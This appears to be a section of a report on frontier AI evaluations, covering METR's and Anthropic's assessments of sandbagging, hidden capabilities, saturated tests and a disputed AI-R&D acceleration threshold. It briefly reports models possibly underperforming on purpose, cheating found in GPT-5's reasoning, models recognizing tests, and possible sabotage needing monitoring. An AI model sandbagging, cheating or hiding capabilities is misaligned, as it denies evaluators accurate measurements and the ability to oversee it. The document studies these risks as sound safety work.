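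A model might also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for this in GPT-5. An AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the measured capabilities weren't misleading.

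Such checks don't remove the doubt completely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It lists limitations of this argument, including that the models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes and may recognize tests more often than it thinks.

Even a genuine failure can mislead an evaluator who makes too few attempts. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten independent attempts in a row, but a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. If one success is enough to cause serious harm, the test has to reflect how many attempts an attacker could make.

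Evaluators also have to decide which runs count. METR (2026) began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated some of the runs. The same attempts can then support different conclusions about what the model cannot do.

### When the model stops failing

The argument from failure requires a task that the model fails, and such tasks are becoming scarce. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR couldn't establish one, and would have needed more hard tasks to do so from testing alone. The model still made poor decisions in a separate research task, such as focusing on the wrong measures of success. From this and other evidence, METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects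 lasting several weeks.

Anthropic had faced the same problem in February. Most of its tests of autonomy were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 employees at random and all of them had answered "no", up to 17% of its staff could plausibly have disagreed.

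METR still accepted that the risk was very low. Its own tests had since shown that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

Once a model stops failing the stand-in tasks, its developer has to argue that it is safe for some other reason. For models that might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic's policy says the case for safety may at first rely heavily on what the models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the case will probably also need monitoring, restricted access and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

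### Inferring danger from success

The opposite inference, from passing the stand-in to possibly being able to do the dangerous task, calls for a harder stand-in. Passing the easy, closely related task in the table raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 21%, because many harmless models pass it too. Passing the very hard task raises the chance to 74%, but failing it is much less reassuring than failing the easy one.

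An evaluator who wants both kinds of evidence therefore needs at least two stand-in tasks. One should be easy enough that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass, and the other hard enough that a harmless model would almost certainly fail. Success on the easy task is then a reason to investigate, and success on the hard one is strong evidence of danger.

How cautious a developer should be depends on how much harm each mistake could do. If it wrongly concludes that a model is safe, people may use the model to cause serious harm. Wrongly concluding that a model is dangerous deprives users of a useful system, including people who would have used it to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic also says in its policy that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections may set the pace of AI development.

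Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

If missing a real danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should restrict the model whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. In the table, only a failure on the easy, closely related task brings the chance below that level, so failing either of the other two stand-ins wouldn't justify an unrestricted release.

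Partial restrictions can reduce the harm from false alarms. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview but gave it to organizations that could use it to secure their software, so they still benefited from the model. The difference between finding and exploiting flaws mattered less for this decision than for measuring the model's progress. Even if earlier models were already good at finding flaws, a jump in the ability to exploit them could make attacks more likely to succeed.

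### A disputed warning threshold

The dispute over whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research enough to cross a warning threshold shows how hard these inferences have become. Under Anthropic's policy, a developer's models cross this threshold if they can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, at double the earlier rate, partly because AI is automating the research.

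Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computation, so a year at double the rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily be enough, since twice the work doesn't always produce twice the progress. The doubled rate must also exceed the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

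Measuring the pace of progress avoids some of the problems with stand-in tasks, because evaluators can look for the effect they are worried about instead of inferring it from a test. It also covers models that are never released to the public. For example, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to release "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos.

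In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its best estimate just below two but said it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

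METR, which had read the private version, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold by July.

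The two positions were therefore closer than they sound, because such measurements are too uncertain to distinguish an estimate of 1.97 from 2 with much confidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's broader study found Anthropic's capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. If the 1.97 were equally uncertain, the chance that the true factor was above 2 would be just under half. The policy also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling, which the factor alone can't establish.

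The disagreement about the threshold didn't extend to the danger in July. An early warning is meant to come before the risk is high, so the threshold could be crossed while the risk was still low, as METR believed it was. Treating the crossing as proof of catastrophic ability would repeat the mistake of inferring danger from success on an easy stand-in task.

Measurements of progress also rely on stand-in tasks. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the study thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. These tasks are easier to score than choosing a research direction, and models are much better at them. Progress on them may therefore overstate progress on research as a whole. But it could understate the effect on the company if faster engineering gives researchers time to test many more ideas.

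On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it announced in a filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Both statements can be true because the policy lets the company count a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet seen.

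A good reason to allow this is that benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them has happened, as Zinner points out. Anthropic acknowledged in a filing that it recognized a significant acceleration only afterward. Waiting for clear results would delay the warning, while acting on forecasts means accepting prediction error that grows when models or training methods change.

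Forecasts are also harder for outsiders to check. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed this evidence, which includes forecasts for future models, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also doesn't say in its filing which models it expects to bring the acceleration, how large the acceleration will be or when it will come.
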